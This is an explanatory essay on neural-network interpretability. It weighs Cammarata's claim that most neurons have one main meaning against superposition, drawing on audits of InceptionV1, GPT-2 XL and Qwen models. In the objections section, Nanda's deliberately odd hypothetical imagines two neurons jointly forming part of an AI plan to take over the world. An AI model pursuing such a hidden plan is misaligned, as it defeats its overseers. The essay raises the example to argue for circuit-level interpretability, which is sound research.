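The best-known polysemantic neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen its images hundreds of times before spending a few seconds considering what they might have in common. According to the extracts that Mowshowitz published, it was almost instantly obvious that they shared a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, as does the front of a car seen at an angle.

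An explanation based on looking at the images needs to be tested on new ones. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

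These results contradict the usual account of such neurons. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an earlier explainer, suggests testing for a shared property such as sleekness by checking whether snakes and ferrets also excite the neuron. It reports that in similar tests, researchers found that only cats and cars excited the neuron. A neuron with two arbitrary meanings would not be expected to respond to a pool table, so the responses to the new stimuli are good evidence of a shared pattern.

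They don't show that the V shape explains the whole response. A dobermann's face is fairly pointed, so "pointed things" is too broad a description. The optimised images from 2020 also contained whiskers, eyes and fur, which a plain V detector would not need. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This is a more modest claim than saying the neuron detects V shapes instead.

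Drawings could show how much the shape contributes, as they did for curves. If a bare V excites 4e:55 nearly as much as a cat's face does, the details of the cat matter little. If a bare V excites it weakly and a cat with a rounded outline excites it strongly, the older description was more accurate.

Cammarata also reports more than a hundred "pose" neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Such neurons could explain the circuit originally used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature in mixed4c spreads over apparent dog detectors in the next layer. If some of those detectors respond to a pose and not to a dog, a car in the same pose would be expected to excite them.

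In 2020 the researchers thought the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination, a claim that anyone with the network's weights can check. The group never found another circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none published since.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning during training, develops new meanings from it, and then develops further meanings from those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

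The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, but at that time Cammarata hadn't watched neurons develop over training. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Recursive generalisation | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that share a neuron | Similar from the network's point of view | Often unrelated, but rarely present together |
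| A new meaning during training | Grows out of an existing one | Can appear wherever it causes little interference |
| A network with fewer neurons | Each neuron covers a broader concept | Each neuron takes on more unrelated concepts |
| Neurons in the next layer | Can use the shared meaning directly | Must combine several neurons to separate the meanings |

Cammarata describes superposition as a knot that the network could have tied in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from which things a neuron groups together. This claim is somewhat stronger than the toy models support. In those models, correlations between features strongly influenced which ones overlapped, so groupings produced by superposition can still have a pattern.

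Recursive generalisation has the opposite weakness, because it can explain almost any grouping after the fact. Enough intermediate steps could connect a cat to a car through headlights and eyes, or through things found in a driveway. The explanation becomes testable if the intermediate meanings have to appear during training, in the right order. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons available. They spread to adjacent meanings, as the hypothesis predicts, but deciding what counts as adjacent takes judgement.

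The strongest evidence from vision comes from changing the network's design. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the problem look worse. When the architecture was later improved, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable.

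The improved network had cleaner neurons but no more of them, so a shortage of neurons doesn't easily explain why the original ones were messy. However, the last layer is a favourable place to find clean neurons. It has 1,024 neurons and the network distinguishes only 1,000 classes, so each class could have its own neuron. A middle layer may have to represent many more properties than it has neurons, so clean neurons in the last layer don't prove that superposition is absent earlier in the network.

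Cammarata also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, where the larger versions used several. This matches the third row of the table, but the evidence would be stronger with a measure of how broad or mixed each neuron was.

### From 1.7% to 90%

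The figures that drew the most attention concern language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. InceptionV1's neurons have only a positive end because the ReLU removes everything below zero. Many recent language models use SwiGLU neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the input x:

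a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is strongly positive. The first factor therefore acts as a gate, and the second factor can make the product strongly positive or negative. The neuron then adds *a***w** to the residual stream, where **w** is a fixed vector, so positive and negative values of *a* shift the residual stream in opposite directions.

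A neuron that fired positively for cats and negatively for cars would have two clean poles, each with one main meaning, but many people would call it polysemantic. Even if such neurons count as clean, the share of clean neurons could be below 90%. If every neuron used both poles, and each pole had a 90% chance of being clean independently of the other, only 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of neurons would be clean at both.

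The two studies also covered different models. The 2023 project included all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, so 1.7% is about 5,200 neurons. Cammarata has since returned to that model with modern AI tools and, according to the Hindustan Times, estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The margin of error from sampling alone would be about four percentage points, far less than the gap between 1.7% and 70%.

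GPT-2 XL hasn't changed, so that gap must come from the tools and the standard. The 2023 project tested whether an automatically written explanation was good enough. The new audits test whether a neuron has one main function, and a neuron could easily meet that standard even if its explanation predicts its activations poorly. Mowshowitz likewise points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Scoring the new explanations by the 2023 method would show how much of the gap is due to better tools.

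Cammarata's estimate also depends on how weak an activation the audit includes and on whether related subjects count as the same thing. For example, Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the Titanic that activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Among strong activations in smaller samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

Some apparent extra meanings came from flaws in the tools. The Titanic neuron often served to predict that "boat" would come next, but the tool analyzed only the preceding text, so the neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions. In another model, a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on Base64 strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words.

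### Objections and replies

Several OpenAI employees greeted the essay as a major moment in science, but many interpretability researchers were more measured. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and had replicated some of the early work on sparse autoencoders, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

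Cammarata partly accepts that the boundary is a matter of choice. The essay treats the percentages as a rough guide and says it matters little whether two closely related idioms count as one thing, and more why they share a neuron. Cammarata would describe a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and thinks the label "polysemantic" often reflects the observer's explanation more than the neuron itself.

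This reply works for the "pr" neuron, where the hidden link was real and verifiable. But a researcher who assumes that there is always a link will keep looking until they find one. Researchers could check the standard by secretly including fake neurons in an audit, each made by adding the activations of two randomly chosen neurons. If the auditors often found one main job for these as well, the 90% figure would mean much less.

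In Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. They traced which earlier neurons caused each neuron to fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into what they call modes. This method relies less than the essay does on whether meanings seem related, because two inputs that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the network handles them in the same way.

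Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the others. In the rest, only a few modes mattered. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their position is narrower and better supported than the one suggested by the title of Cammarata's essay.

They also tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. Zimmermann's study of vision models showed that accuracy can drop on harder ones, since people did much worse with less extreme photographs. A description such as "cats or cars" could also pass this test, so the grouping into modes is better evidence about polysemanticity.

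A harder test used descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues removed the neuron and measured how much of the damage the simulated activations repaired. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. AI agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions included at least one real cause of firing.

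Nanda also objects that understanding part of what a neuron does does not guarantee understanding the rest. His deliberately odd example is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Describing each neuron correctly would not reveal the plan, because the plan depends on both firing together. Nanda therefore wants explanations to cover how neurons connect in circuits as well as what each one does.

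Tigges and colleagues offer a partial answer. On each pass through the model, they set the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of these neurons' effect therefore comes from their strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. *Curve Detectors* assumed something similar when it weighted 3b:379's firings by strength, but it did not test the assumption by removing the weak ones.

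But an average loss can hide rare failures. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2, and removing the weak activations raises the loss from 1 to 10 on one token in every 10,000. The average rises by 0.0009, or less than 0.05%. A change of 2.9% is more than 60 times as large, so some rare behaviour could easily have disappeared completely. Assurance about dangerous behaviour would require testing for it directly.

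### Neurons in circuits and in the output

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a behaviour with neurons does not take many more units than explaining it with SAE features, provided that the comparison uses the right set of numbers. We would expect it to take many more if neurons were a poor way to divide up a network.

An MLP layer expands each token's vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, then compresses the result into the vector it adds to the residual stream. The axes of that compressed vector are not neurons, and no nonlinear function acts on them separately. Arora and colleagues instead built circuits from the activations before compression. These circuits needed about as few units as those built from SAE features and reproduced the model's behaviour about as faithfully.

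This removes one practical reason for training an autoencoder, but it is weaker evidence about whether neurons are polysemantic. Each circuit explains only one task, so if a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its response to cats won't complicate a circuit for a task that involves only cars. The same neuron could appear in two sparse circuits with a different meaning in each.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires in text about the Gospel writer John and about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John".

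An existing automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. Someone relying on it would probably call the neuron polysemantic, although its effect is simple. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so Shone and Dunlap interpret that vector with a tool called the J-lens. They check their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

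That figure measures something different from Cammarata's 90%. A neuron could fire for several unrelated reasons and still contribute only one concept each time. The contribution may matter more for predicting the model's answer, but the reasons for firing still matter for finding out what the model has detected in the input. The John neuron, for example, fires for both the Gospel and the program.

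Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers compared neurons with trained tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, which is useful because neurons need no further training.

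### Superposition outside the neurons

Finding neurons that each respond to a single feature would not show that networks avoid superposition altogether. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating superposition and polysemantic neurons as the same thing. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, but it may still represent more features than it has dimensions.

Simple counting suggests that GPT-2 XL's residual stream represents features in overlapping directions. The model has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a stream with 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 of their output directions can be at right angles to one another. If even 10% of the neurons have distinct meanings that later layers need to read, the stream has to represent over 30,000 features, and their directions must overlap. The more neurons Cammarata finds separate meanings for, the more overlap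 there must be.

Liu, Liu and Gore found direct evidence of overlap in the output layers of several families of language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that these models represent every token in their vocabulary, although there are far more tokens than dimensions. The overlaps between the tokens' vectors shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width of the model, as does the average squared dot product between random unit vectors.

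The essay's claim that networks use "one learning principle, not two" is therefore too broad if it also covers the residual stream. Cammarata's evidence is about which features share a neuron. Each neuron could represent a single feature even if the neurons' outputs were packed tightly together in the residual stream.

InceptionV1 has no residual stream, but its bottlenecks also compress activations. If superposition affects the curve circuit anywhere, the 32-channel bottleneck in mixed3b's 5×5 branch is a likely place. Superposition may not occur even there, because a branch that specialises in curves might need no more than 32 properties of the layer below.

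### What this means for the curve detectors

Both sides agree about the ten original curve neurons. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues explained why these neurons respond weakly to edges and angles, and Cammarata now applies much the same reasoning to neurons in general. The reasoning was more convincing for curves because the researchers could trace the weights and vary the drawings.

The double curve neuron, mixed3b/n/359, is a harder case. Gorton's autoencoder largely split it into two single curve features, but Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B would probably have put a neuron like this among those with two related jobs. The split can still be useful, because someone tracing a circuit may need to know which curve was present.

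But the split doesn't require superposition. The autoencoder could separate the two curves because other neurons in the branch respond differently to them. The earlier three-neuron example also had a neuron with two meanings, although the layer had room for every feature.

Features spread over several branches don't require superposition either. A direction that involves many neurons shows only that the feature doesn't align with any single neuron. Showing superposition would require finding more than 480 independent features in the layer, and the many curve features may not be independent, since they may be points on a single continuous loop. Gorton calls the arrangement "cross-branch superposition", but the measurements don't establish that superposition explains it.

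Cammarata's objection to the car circuit also applies here, because a spread-out direction matters to the network only if something later uses it. To check this, researchers could adapt Arora and colleagues' comparison. They could keep only the k most important inputs from mixed3b to a circle detector in mixed4a, and find how large k must be before the detector responds normally. If the detector needs far fewer SAE features than neurons, the features better describe what mixed4a uses. If the numbers are similar, splitting the neurons has gained little for that circuit.

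Researchers could test whether recursive generalisation or superposition explains the curve family by training InceptionV1 with mixed3b at several widths, using several random seeds for each, and measuring every neuron's response to drawn curves. Curves suit this dispute unusually well because the difference between two orientations can be measured in degrees, so nobody has to judge whether two meanings are related.

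Suppose ten neurons each cover 36 degrees of the circle in the full-sized network, and a narrower network has room for only five. If neurons generalise, each of the five should respond to one continuous range of about 72 degrees. If the network uses superposition, each should keep roughly its narrow tuning but respond to two separate ranges, as n/359 does, and other neurons should help the next layer distinguish between them. The two ranges should also tend to be orientations that rarely occur at the same place in a photograph. If the ranges were paired at random, their spacing should not follow this pattern.

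The researchers could run a second test on copies of the network saved at different stages of training. A neuron could reach a distant orientation through a series of related shapes, as "iy" led to "do it yourself", so they should also draw circles, spirals and S-curves. If the neuron responds to these shapes first and its response to the second range of curves develops from them, that would favour recursive generalisation, even for a neuron with two separate ranges. Cammarata has already trained InceptionV1 at many sizes, so part of this experiment may need only those networks and a set of drawn curves.
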